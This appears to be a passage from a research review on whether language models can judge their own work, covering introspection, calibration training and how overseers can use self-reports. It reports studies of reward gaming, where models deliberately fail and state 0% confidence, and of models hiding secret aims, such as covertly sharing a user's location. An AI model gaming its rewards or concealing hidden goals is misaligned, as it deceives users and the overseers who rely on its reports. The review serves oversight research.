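| What the model received | Estimates about itself | Estimates about "capable AI agents in general" | Other models' estimates about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Asking about AI agents in general predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as asking the model about itself, and so did averaging what other models wrote about themselves. Each model's estimates fitted its own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25. The best predictor, at 0.53, was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which didn't require asking the model anything.

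This wasn't because all the models behaved alike. They mostly agreed on which school subjects were hard, which left little individual behaviour to know about. But in tests of whether agents followed company policies, the models differed greatly, and their self-estimates still correlated only weakly with their actual results (0.11 to 0.22), even when they saw the test questions. Those tests are less conclusive, because a model that sees only the opening of a long interaction may be unable to predict the rest.

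Asking in the second person did lead models to judge themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. They estimated lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description and 9 when they had the questions. They also rated themselves higher on tests where a high score was good.

Showing a model its own track record raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 with the same record. The useful information was in the record, and the model was no better than an outsider at using it.

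### Acting on confidence

A model's statements about itself may be a poor measure of the self-knowledge it can use. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's correct answers by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. A model with a useful sense of its own confidence should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself.

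Models did this to a small extent. Ackerman correlated their choices with whether they had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation never exceeded 0.3. The correlation with the spread of the model's token probabilities across the answer options reached nearly 0.5. This suggests that models have some internal sense of uncertainty and act on it, but that this uncertainty only roughly predicts whether they are right.

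They also relied heavily on visible clues, and often misread them. Nearly 30% of the clues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. Several models, for example, delegated questions with numerical answers although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than its stronger member would have done alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

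These results don't quite establish privileged access, because Ackerman didn't test whether another model could predict which questions the first one would get wrong. He did control for the clues he could list, including the model's own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer. That estimate should account for much of the model's general sense of how difficult a question is.

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model reads a question it has answered before, in a new conversation that leaves out its answer. Ackerman tells the model that its answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have said. Many models changed their answers more often than when told that their response had been lost in transmission, but at best about half as much as they should have. For three OpenAI models, none of the simpler strategies that he considered,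 such as choosing at random, could explain the result on either set of questions.

### Noticing a change from inside

A more direct approach is to alter a model's activations and ask whether it detects the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a Claude model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted those on ordinary text, which left a representation of something like "all caps". He then added this to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and associated the thought with loudness or shouting. It reported this before writing anything that could have given the concept away, so it can't have inferred this from its own output.

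Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected concepts at the best strength and layer (one of the network's successive stages of computation). Other models succeeded less often. Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail, and that they often add details about their experience that nobody can check.

Even when a model passes a test of introspection, passing may require less self-knowledge than it seems to. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a model nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The researchers also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, and it was right 99.1% of the time. Even in an untrained network with random weights, a probe found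 the disturbed sentence 37.2% of the time.

Almost any method of reading the activations can detect a disturbance this strong, so a model can report it without a general ability to inspect its own processing. The result also depends on which layer is disturbed. The same model's accuracy dropped to 37.7% when the researchers disturbed a later layer. Ordinary mistakes are also different from these disturbances, because a model that misunderstands a task has nothing foreign in its activations to detect.

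### Signals of error that stated confidence leaves out

For an overseer, the most useful private knowledge would be a model's sense that its answer is wrong. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model might produce a confidence figure. The model might report the strength of the signal that produced the answer, which is much like reporting the token probability. It would then give high confidence to a wrong answer that came with a strong signal, and could never catch such an error this way. Or it might evaluate the answer separately, in which case it could recognize an error after committing to the answer.

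Models' activations seem to hold more information about whether they are right than their stated confidence does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compared an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model's stated confidence with a probe of its activations on 3,020 forecasts. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Kale found that probes outperformed the stated confidence of open models on facts, logic and mathematics. Through most of the network, probes were also better calibrated when they used activations from after a solution rather than before it. Working on a problem therefore seems to add some information about success, whether or not the model reports it.

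This calibration comparison favors the probes, because researchers fit them to answers with known outcomes but leave the stated confidence uncorrected. The forecasting model was right more often when it stated 93% confidence than when it stated 75%, so Platt scaling could remove much of its calibration error without using the model's internals.

Recalibration can do little for many small models because, like Reporter A, they give nearly the same figure every time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does. The paper calls this a "readout failure", meaning that the model has the signal but its stated confidence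 doesn't reflect it. The wording of the question may be partly responsible. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that stated confidence changes with the phrasing of the prompt, yet most tests use only one phrasing.

A signal in the activations may still reflect only how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined activations from before the model gave its answer. Early in the reasoning, these activations added little to a prediction of success that already accounted for the question's difficulty. But they did help distinguish right answers from wrong answers to the same question, which is more useful to an overseer.

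The signal may not be private to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct, using either that model's activations or another model's. On full sets of mathematics questions, the other model's activations worked just as well. On factual questions, they worked about as well for two of the three models. This comparison can miss private knowledge, though. If two models fail on the same questions, a probe of either one will predict the other's failures, and any difference between the probes will show only on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

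*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were right. Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers. Even when the models couldn't see the answers they were judging, which was meant to make knowing more matter less, they showed little special knowledge of themselves. An overseer who wants to know whether an answer is right should therefore generally prefer a stronger judge to the model that wrote it.

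### Remembering how one task went

Most of these experiments test whether a model knows what it is like in general, or what it would do in an imagined case. Reviewing finished work requires knowledge of one particular run. A model could have one kind of knowledge without the other, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest why. A model answers a single prompt in one computation, which training could connect to the model's report about it. Its failure rate across thousands of prompts doesn't appear in any one computation, so the model can't look it up. If they are right, the poor results they found on general habits don't rule out better knowledge of a single task.

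But a language model has no separate memory of a session. At each step it works from the text in its context and the activations it has computed from that text. If a new session of the same model receives exactly the same text in the same layout, it will compute practically the same activations and token probabilities. The original session has more information only if the new one is missing something. In practice it often is, because developers may remove the model's hidden reasoning from the record, or the reviewer may see only the final output. Putting the transcript in the user's message also changes the activations and, as the tests of leniency showed, the verdict.

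This may explain why Zhang and colleagues found so little difference when they had models judge long tasks in a separate call with the complete record.

One of Lindsey's experiments suggests that a different model reading the same transcript could miss something, because it would compute different activations. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. He then repeated the test but injected the concept of bread into the model's activations at a point before the reply, and the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was identical both times. Opus 4.1 was therefore using its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to write the word, which an outsider with only the transcript could not have done.

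An agent that could reliably check its work against its intentions might notice text that someone else had planted there. This check would help much less with the failures that overseers most need to catch. For example, an agent that misreads a requirement intends to write every line of the faulty patch, so the check would find nothing wrong.

Researchers could test whether agents have private knowledge of their own failures by having an agent attempt the same task several times and judge each attempt at the end. A fresh copy of the agent and an equally capable model from another family would then judge the same attempts from the complete transcripts. If the agent and its copy separated good attempts from bad ones better than the other model did, they would be using something beyond the transcript. None of the introspection experiments described here made that comparison on long tasks.

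## Which ways of asking or training improve the judgement?

Training improves models' judgement of their own work far more than rewording the question does. In one experiment, rewarding a small model for truthful confidence cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Asking a model how much effort a task took often works better than asking how confident it is. Another kind of training makes models more willing to admit what they already know, but it doesn't seem to help them find mistakes they haven't noticed. Nearly all of these results come from short questions rather than long tasks, and some of the methods improve predictions made before a task rather than judgements made after it.

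### Asking for an estimate without the answers

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. The model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly. It then answers them in response to a separate prompt, so the estimate is a prediction. The researchers compared this method with two kinds of postdiction. In one, the model gave its confidence along with each answer. In the other, it answered all ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right.

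The multiple-choice questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The table gives the average ECE over these nine sets.

| Model | Confidence with each answer | Estimate after ten answers | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

These averages come from the paper's results for each set, because its own averages for Claude and GPT-4o seem to be swapped. The paper reports a 58.4% cut in ECE for GPT-4o compared with ordinary confidence ratings, but that figure matches Claude's results, and GPT-4o's cut was about 43%.

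Much of the improvement for Llama and Claude seems to come from a general drop in confidence. Both answered about 90% of the college biology questions correctly, and on those questions the method made their calibration worse, raising Llama's ECE from 0.01 to 0.17 and Claude's from 0.04 to 0.17. Only GPT-4o's estimates followed the difficulty of the questions more closely than before. The paper reports no AUROC, and an estimate that covers ten questions can't show an overseer which answers are wrong.

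The result also depends on how poor the postdictions were. Llama scored between 53% and 65% on the high-school and college physics and chemistry sets, and the published figures imply that its average estimate afterwards was 80% on each of the four. Since those estimates hardly depended on its answers, little is lost by asking for a prediction instead. A prediction would leave out much more information for an agent whose transcript contains failed commands and test results.

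Prompts can also shift confidence without changing performance. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the models became more confident when told to play an expert and less confident when told to play a layman, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Similarly, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models trust an answer less when it appears in the user's turn.

### Asking about effort and ability

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other self-ratings predict a model's success better than its confidence rating does. Twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, worked on 38 kinds of task, from coding and mathematics to translation and moral judgement. After each response, the model gave seven ratings from 1 to 10. Three concerned competence: the effort the task took, how well the model had understood it, and its ability to do it. Three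 concerned feelings and motives, such as how pleasant the task was. The model always rated its confidence last, so that this rating couldn't influence the others.

Questions about effort and ability predicted failure best. On average, the best question for each model had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.10 higher than confidence. This overstates what an overseer would gain, because the researchers chose the best of seven questions after seeing the results. But the effort question was the best one more often than any other, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It was also the best calibrated, and was sometimes slightly pessimistic, while confidence was nearly always too high. Questions about feelings and motives were of little use.

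Asking the model about its effort worked best for tasks that required several steps of reasoning, while asking about its ability or confidence more often worked best when it only had to recall a fact. Recalling the wrong prize-winner's name takes no more effort than recalling the right one, so effort doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct.

Effort ratings may work for the same reason that speed and ease help people judge their own answers. The model provides a clue, and the overseer draws the conclusion. But models may just be rating how hard that type of task usually is. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that effort ratings still predicted failure after they accounted for response length, and that competence ratings mostly still did after they accounted for an outside rating of task difficulty. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks. But the study doesn't compare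 good and bad attempts at the same task.

Averaging all seven ratings gave worse predictions than confidence alone. A formula fitted to known outcomes did better, raising AUROC by 0.11 for commercial models and 0.17 for open ones on the harder tasks. An overseer with a record of past results could easily fit such a formula.

The researchers also used the questions for prediction, telling models to reflect on them before deciding whether to answer. Claude got 28.2% of the hard tasks right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it was right on 32.2% of the tasks it attempted, rising to 35.2% if it first reflected on its confidence and 39.4% if it reflected on effort. Gemini's score rose only from 52.4% to 53.0%. Its ratings contained useful information, but it didn't act on them and rarely chose well which tasks to decline.

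### Changing the scale or asking again

When models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, they mostly use a few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of all its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions, and was right on 79% of those.

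A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better. Dai and Wang measured this with a ratio from psychology, which divides how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by how well it could, given the person's performance. A value of 1 means that no information is lost. The shorter scale raised the ratio by 0.03 to 0.08 for all seven models in this comparison. The size of this gain is hard to interpret because they calculated both parts of the ratio from confidence ratings, whereas psychologists calculate one part from the answers themselves.

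Restricting the rating scale can worsen models' judgement more than choosing a good scale improves it. When the lowest allowed rating was 60, the models' ratings clustered even closer to 100, and GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, more than a fifth of the weakest model's ratings were clearly outside the range.

An overseer can use repeated sampling in two ways: have the model do the task several times and check whether the results agree, or ask it several times about the same result. The first method had mixed results. Averaging confidence over three attempts gave worse calibration (a higher ECE) than a single rating for all three models Xu and colleagues tested. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that a grading model's stated confidence was better calibrated than the agreement between its repeated grades in all six comparisons. Agreement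 is a coarse measure, since five votes can produce only a few different values. Other researchers, however, have found that agreement works better than stated confidence.

Repeating a long task takes a lot of compute, and it may show only that the task is hard, not whether the delivered attempt failed. Asking the model again about one result takes less but adds little. Averaging its answers can remove random variation but not a mistake that it makes every time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model analyse the same answer several times and averaged its confidence. This improved the Brier score only modestly, because the model mostly gave similar figures each time.

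As described earlier, prompting reviewers to look for bugs improved calibration on software patches, but mainly by lowering their estimates. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that prompting alone could not fix miscalibration in tool-using agents, and proposed training accuracy and confidence together.

### How a reward can favour truthful confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model only for correct answers. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, so the model has no incentive to report doubt. Developers can change this by adding a *proper scoring rule*, a reward that is highest on average when the model's stated confidence equals its real chance of being correct.

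The Brier score gives such a rule. Suppose that an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct and the model states a confidence of $q$. The outcome $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the reward is $-(q-y)^2$. With probability $p$ the model receives $-(1-q)^2$, and otherwise it receives $-q^2$. The average is

$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$. The first term is at most zero, and equals zero only when $q=p$, so the model scores highest by reporting the truth.

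Some penalties for being wrong lack this property. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, not squared. A model with a 70% chance of being right would then receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so this rule would train it to exaggerate its confidence.

### Gaming the reward

The Brier reward alone can favour a deliberately wrong answer over an honest attempt. A model that states its true chance of success, $p$, loses $p(1-p)$ on average, which is zero when either success or failure is certain. With a 60% chance of being right, a truthful model loses 0.24 on average, but it could lose nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

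Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding one point for a correct answer. The average reward becomes

$$p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

This is the same formula as the expected points in the dot-counting experiment, where people earned money for stating what they believed. When the model states its confidence truthfully, the formula reduces to $p^2$, which rises with the chance of success, so the model does best by giving its best answer and stating its real confidence.

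Tan, Lin and colleagues prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) that the Brier penalty can't make deliberate failure worthwhile if its weight is no more than that of the point for correctness. If the penalty counts four times as much as the point, a truthful model with a 60% chance of being correct earns $0.6-4\times0.24=-0.36$ on average and would do better by failing on purpose. A logarithmic penalty is unsafe at any weight because it has no upper limit. In experiments on reading and mathematics questions, they found that models could learn to give up on selected questions under the flawed rewards, while the sound rewards were resistant to this.

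They also designed sound rewards that punish overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, or the reverse. Models trained with these rewards tended to err on the side with the smaller penalty. An overseer who cares most about missed failures could therefore punish overconfidence more heavily, so that the model errs towards underconfidence.

These proofs assume that the answer's correctness is beyond dispute, so they offer no protection when a persuasive report can mislead the grader. Rewarding an agent for each fault it admits could lead it to invent faults. The Brier rule discourages blanket pessimism, since stating a 20% chance of success on tasks that succeed 60% of the time adds $0.4^2=0.16$ to the average penalty per task. This works only if the overseer can check the outcomes used in training.

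### What the rewards achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and then a confidence figure, so the figure is a postdiction.

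| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other question sets | AUROC on those sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and truthful confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness seems to have stated almost 100% confidence every time. It was wrong on 37% of the questions, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, as they would be if it always claimed certainty. Recalibration could have corrected its ECE, so the more important gain from the new reward is the rise in AUROC. Even so, the model trained with the new reward had a Brier score of 0.21, only a little better than the 0.235 it would have had by stating its average accuracy every time.

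Discrimination may have improved partly because the model noticed that a paragraph was missing, which an outsider could see too. But the improvement carried over to other question sets, which had no such clue. Calibration carried over less well. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and on unfamiliar questions the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

The new reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. When the model trained only for correctness was told to analyse its uncertainty, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis.

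Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict whether the first model's answers were right. Its predictions were slightly worse than the first model's own trained confidence on the two-paragraph questions, with an AUROC of 0.66, but clearly better on mathematics, with 0.78 against 0.67. The separate model generalized worse to new kinds of question in both cases.

Some limits come from having the model write its confidence as text. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can only strengthen confidence figures that the model already produces, so a model that never states 30% is never rewarded for stating it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on coding problems, models trained with calibration rewards still gave the same few confidence values to right and wrong answers.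 It proposes reading confidence through a separate output that training can adjust directly.

A simpler fix is to follow reinforcement learning with a short round of supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of the desired output). *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3's judgements of its own answers from 0.163 to 0.034 while maintaining its accuracy.

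### Rewards for agents

Hathidara applied similar rewards to an agent that predicted, at each step of a simulated task, how likely it was to complete the task. On recorded runs, training raised the AUROC of these predictions from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Some of this only reflected how far the run had got, but the AUROC after training was still 0.63 to 0.81 with the effects of step number and output length removed.

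Hathidara compared six forms of reward for confidence in one of the environments, and all gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88. Training without any reward for confidence reached only 0.56. One of the six, based on the plain distance between confidence and outcome, favours exaggeration. This may still distort the level of confidence, but exaggerated figures can rank attempts well.

The gains were smaller when the agent trained on its own live runs. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but its AUROC in the first three steps rose by only 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for an agent trained just to write its confidence in the right format. As described earlier, much of what it learned was which tasks were hard.

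Developers can also leave the agent unchanged and train a separate model to judge it. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) fits a simple model to features of the agent's whole run, such as how its token probabilities change from step to step. This model outperformed strong alternatives in calibration and discrimination on eight sets of tasks. Unlike training the agent with a reward, this method gives the agent no incentive to change its behaviour.

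### Teaching confidence from consistency

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used supervised fine-tuning in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*. They had GPT-4.1-mini answer each training question ten times, counted how often it gave its most common answer, and looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were correct. On one set of expert questions, for example, answers that appeared eight times out of ten might be right only 35% of the time. They then trained the model to give its most common answer with a confidence close to that accuracy rate. After training, the model produces both in one attempt.

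On new questions of the kinds used in training, ECE fell from between 0.41 and 0.75 to between 0.04 and 0.08. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because the starting values were measured after the researchers had removed from both the training and test data many questions that the model answered consistently, which lowered its accuracy.

They also trained the model on a second task, choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Neither skill carried over to the other. The table shows the effect of each kind of training on confidence in single answers in three new subjects.

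| Test | | Before | Trained on single answers | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| | ECE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Medicine | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| | ECE | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Law | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| | ECE | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns rating and comparing as separate routines. But the model rated a single answer after giving it, and chose between two questions before answering either, so the failure to transfer may partly reflect the difference between judging a past answer and predicting a future one. Either way, an overseer may find that a model trained to state its confidence in trivia answers is no better at ranking ten patches by risk unless its training included ranking.

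Training on both tasks gave the best AUROC in all three subjects, but it didn't improve calibration on questions about common misconceptions. A model is likely to repeat the same popular mistake on these questions, and agreement between its attempts doesn't reveal the mistake. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar overall pattern, except that training on both tasks didn't improve its comparisons.

### Training models to admit what they know

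A model can detect flaws in its work and still report success. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tried to correct this with a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 factual questions at high-school level and made two short conversations from each. The model answers correctly in one and incorrectly in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, including the wrong answers, so it learned both to make mistakes and to admit them.

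The researchers then tested whether this honesty extended to a much more serious case. They gave the model four tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, with instructions that included a secret aim and an order not to reveal it. In one task, the model had to arrange a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The researchers questioned the model afterwards.

| | Original GPT-4.1 | After self-report fine-tuning |
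|---|---|---|
| Detection of a secret aim (F1) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the aim revealed | 0% | 28% to 100%, depending on the task |

The trained model confessed to a secret aim in at most 1% of cases where it had none. In three of the four tasks, it revealed about as much when its instructions supplied an innocent cover story as when they did not. The training changed what the model admitted, but it still pursued the secret aims as successfully as before.

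The results are weaker evidence about honesty under real temptation, because the secret aim was written in the model's instructions and the only incentive to hide it was an order to do so. The training also made the model less likely to follow its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones (61% of the time, down from 72%). Some of its confessions may therefore be disobedience, although Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main cause. An aim acquired in training might be harder to draw out, especially if the model couldn't put it into words.

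The researchers also tried to avoid the side effects by having the original model do the tasks and questioning a fine-tuned copy about the transcripts. The copy detected secret aims almost as well, but revealed fewer details and was more easily misled by cover stories. A developer could therefore use it as a separate reviewer without changing the working agent.

### Unnoticed errors

Self-report fine-tuning doesn't teach a model to detect errors it has missed. In the tests of secret aims, the trained model reported what its instructions told it to do, whether or not it had succeeded. It didn't have to judge the quality of its work.

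Another of Li and colleagues' experiments suggests that honesty and error detection can conflict in training. They chose questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer, so it presumably believed that answer. When the training taught it to call these answers false, as they were, its honesty about secret aims mostly disappeared. Another version taught it to call them true, in line with its apparent beliefs, and much of that honesty returned. Honesty spread to new situations when the model learned to report what it believed. Training it to label errors it couldn't recognize seems to have taught it that its reports needn't match its beliefs.

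Calibration rewards can help with unnoticed errors, but only indirectly. If an agent often misreads a certain kind of requirement, training on outcomes can teach it to be less confident on tasks with such requirements, even when it doesn't find the mistake. Its lower confidence would warn an overseer about risky tasks, but it wouldn't distinguish a sound patch from a faulty one for the same task.

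### The methods compared

The gains below come from different models, tasks and measures, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Method | What improved | Size of the gain | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating without answering (Xu and colleagues) | Calibration, but worse on some easy questions | Average ECE from 0.23–0.33 to 0.13–0.14 | Predictions for sets of ten science questions |
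| Asking about effort or ability (Bhattacharyya and colleagues) | Discrimination; effort also improved calibration | AUROC up by 0.07–0.10 with the best question | Postdictions on 38 kinds of short task |
| Scale from 0 to 20 (Dai and Wang) | Discrimination | Ratio up by 0.03–0.08 | Postdictions for single answers |
| Telling a reviewer to look for bugs (Kaddour and colleagues) | Calibration | ECE down by 0.12–0.13 | Fresh-context reviews of software patches |
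| Reward for correctness and truthful confidence (Damani and colleagues) | Calibration and discrimination | ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 | Postdictions for questions like those in training |
| Reward at each step of a task (Hathidara) | Calibration and discrimination | Live runs: ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12, early AUROC up by 0.05–0.10 | Predictions during simulated tasks |
| Fine-tuning on consistency, both tasks (Steyvers and colleagues) | Discrimination; calibration in two of three subjects | AUROC up by 0.08–0.09, ECE down by 0.08 and 0.18 | Postdictions for single answers in new subjects |
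| Self-report fine-tuning (Li and colleagues) | Honesty | F1 from 0 to 0.98 | Questions about secret instructions after long tasks |

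## What does an overseer gain from a model's self-assessment?

At the accuracy measured so far, a model's self-assessment is a poor reason to accept work unchecked, but it can help an overseer decide what to check first. Even a weak self-assessment has some value for this, because it only has to help the overseer find bad work slightly more often than checking at random would.

### Self-assessment as a sorting test

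Suppose an overseer accepts every piece of work that the model rates highly enough and holds back the rest. Let $b$ be the base rate, $t$ the share of good work that the overseer accepts, and $f$ the share of bad work that slips through with it. Out of $N$ tasks, the overseer accepts $btN$ good pieces and $(1-b)fN$ bad ones. The share of accepted work that is good is therefore

$$\frac{bt}{bt+(1-b)f}$$

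With 100 tasks and a base rate of 0.30, there are 30 good pieces and 70 bad ones. If $t = 0.85$ and $f = 0.72$, the overseer accepts 25.5 good pieces and 50.4 bad ones on average, so about 34% of the accepted work is good, compared with 30% if the overseer accepted everything. If $t = 0.75$ and $f = 0.45$, the overseer accepts 22.5 good pieces and 31.5 bad ones on average, and the share rises to about 42%.

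The two values of $f$ roughly match the rates at which reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study gave high estimates to failed patches, first with an ordinary prompt and then with the bug-finding prompt. The values of $b$ and $t$ are assumptions, though $b$ is close to the success rates of the agents in that study.

Dividing the good accepted work by the bad separates what the report contributes from what was there already:

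$$\frac{\text{good accepted}}{\text{bad accepted}} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

The report contributes only the ratio $t/f$, which is 1.18 in the first example and 1.67 in the second. The table shows how better discrimination or a higher base rate changes the share of accepted work that is good.

| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 60% | Base rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 30% | 60% | 80% |
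| $t = 0.85$, $f = 0.72$ | 34% | 64% | 83% |
| $t = 0.75$, $f = 0.45$ | 42% | 71% | 87% |
| $t = 0.85$, $f = 0.10$ | 78% | 93% | 97% |

So an agent's claims of success can look trustworthy just because the agent is good at the task. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on 361 desktop computer tasks. The stronger one succeeded on 80.3% of them, and 80.7% of its claims to have finished were right, so an overseer would learn almost nothing from its claims. The weaker one succeeded on 32.1%, and 44.9% of its claims were right. Its $t/f$ works out at about 1.7, compared with 1.02 for the stronger agent. An overseer learns more from the weaker agent's claims but is still much better off accepting the stronger agent's work.

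Tests that agents write for themselves do little better as a sorting rule. The results in *FeatureArc* imply that $t$ is about 0.77 and $f$ is about 0.70.

### Four uses and the accuracy they need

| Use | What the report has to get right | Harm if the report is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting work without a check | It lets almost no bad work through, unless the base rate is already high | Faulty work goes into use and nobody looks at it |
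| Choosing what to check first | It ranks bad work below good work more often than not | Confident failures go to the back of the queue |
| Stopping when the agent admits failure | Its admissions are true, even if it makes few of them | The overseer discards or repeats good work |
| Directing a reviewer to specific claims | Its claims are precise enough to check, even if some are false | The reviewer overlooks whatever the agent left out |

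**Accepting work without a check** is the most demanding use. If 30% of the work is good and the overseer wants 95% of the accepted work to be good, $t/f$ must be about 44. An overseer who accepts three quarters of the good work must then accept less than 2% of the bad work. If 80% of the work is good, a ratio of 4.75 is enough, and the same overseer can accept up to 16% of the bad work. The bug-finding reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study accepted 45% of the bad work.

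An overseer cannot safely rely on agreement between models instead. Before the work began, the three models in that study agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed 44% of the time and were right in 38% of those cases.

An overseer can also accept the confident work and send the rest to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, write the reliability of this arrangement as

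$$R = ca + (1-c)h$$

where $c$ is the share of work accepted unchecked, $a$ is the success rate of that work, and $h$ is the success rate of the work a person reviews. They had 16 AI systems answer questions about 750 patient cases, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Answers below a confidence threshold counted as going to a clinician, whom the researchers assumed would get 90% right.

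GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed 39.2% of its answers reviewed, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. These shares are large because the researchers aimed five points above the target to leave a margin. With the same margin, the formula implies that random review would have required checking nearly half the answers for either system. Using stated confidence to choose which answers to review therefore reduced the share reviewed by roughly 9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Sonnet 5.

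The assumed 90% matters a great deal, because human reviewers can do much worse. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In the second sorting example, the overseer holds back 46 pieces of work, of which 38.5 are bad. A perfect reviewer would bring the share of good work across all 100 tasks to 68.5%, but one who repairs 39% of the bad pieces would bring it to only about 45%.

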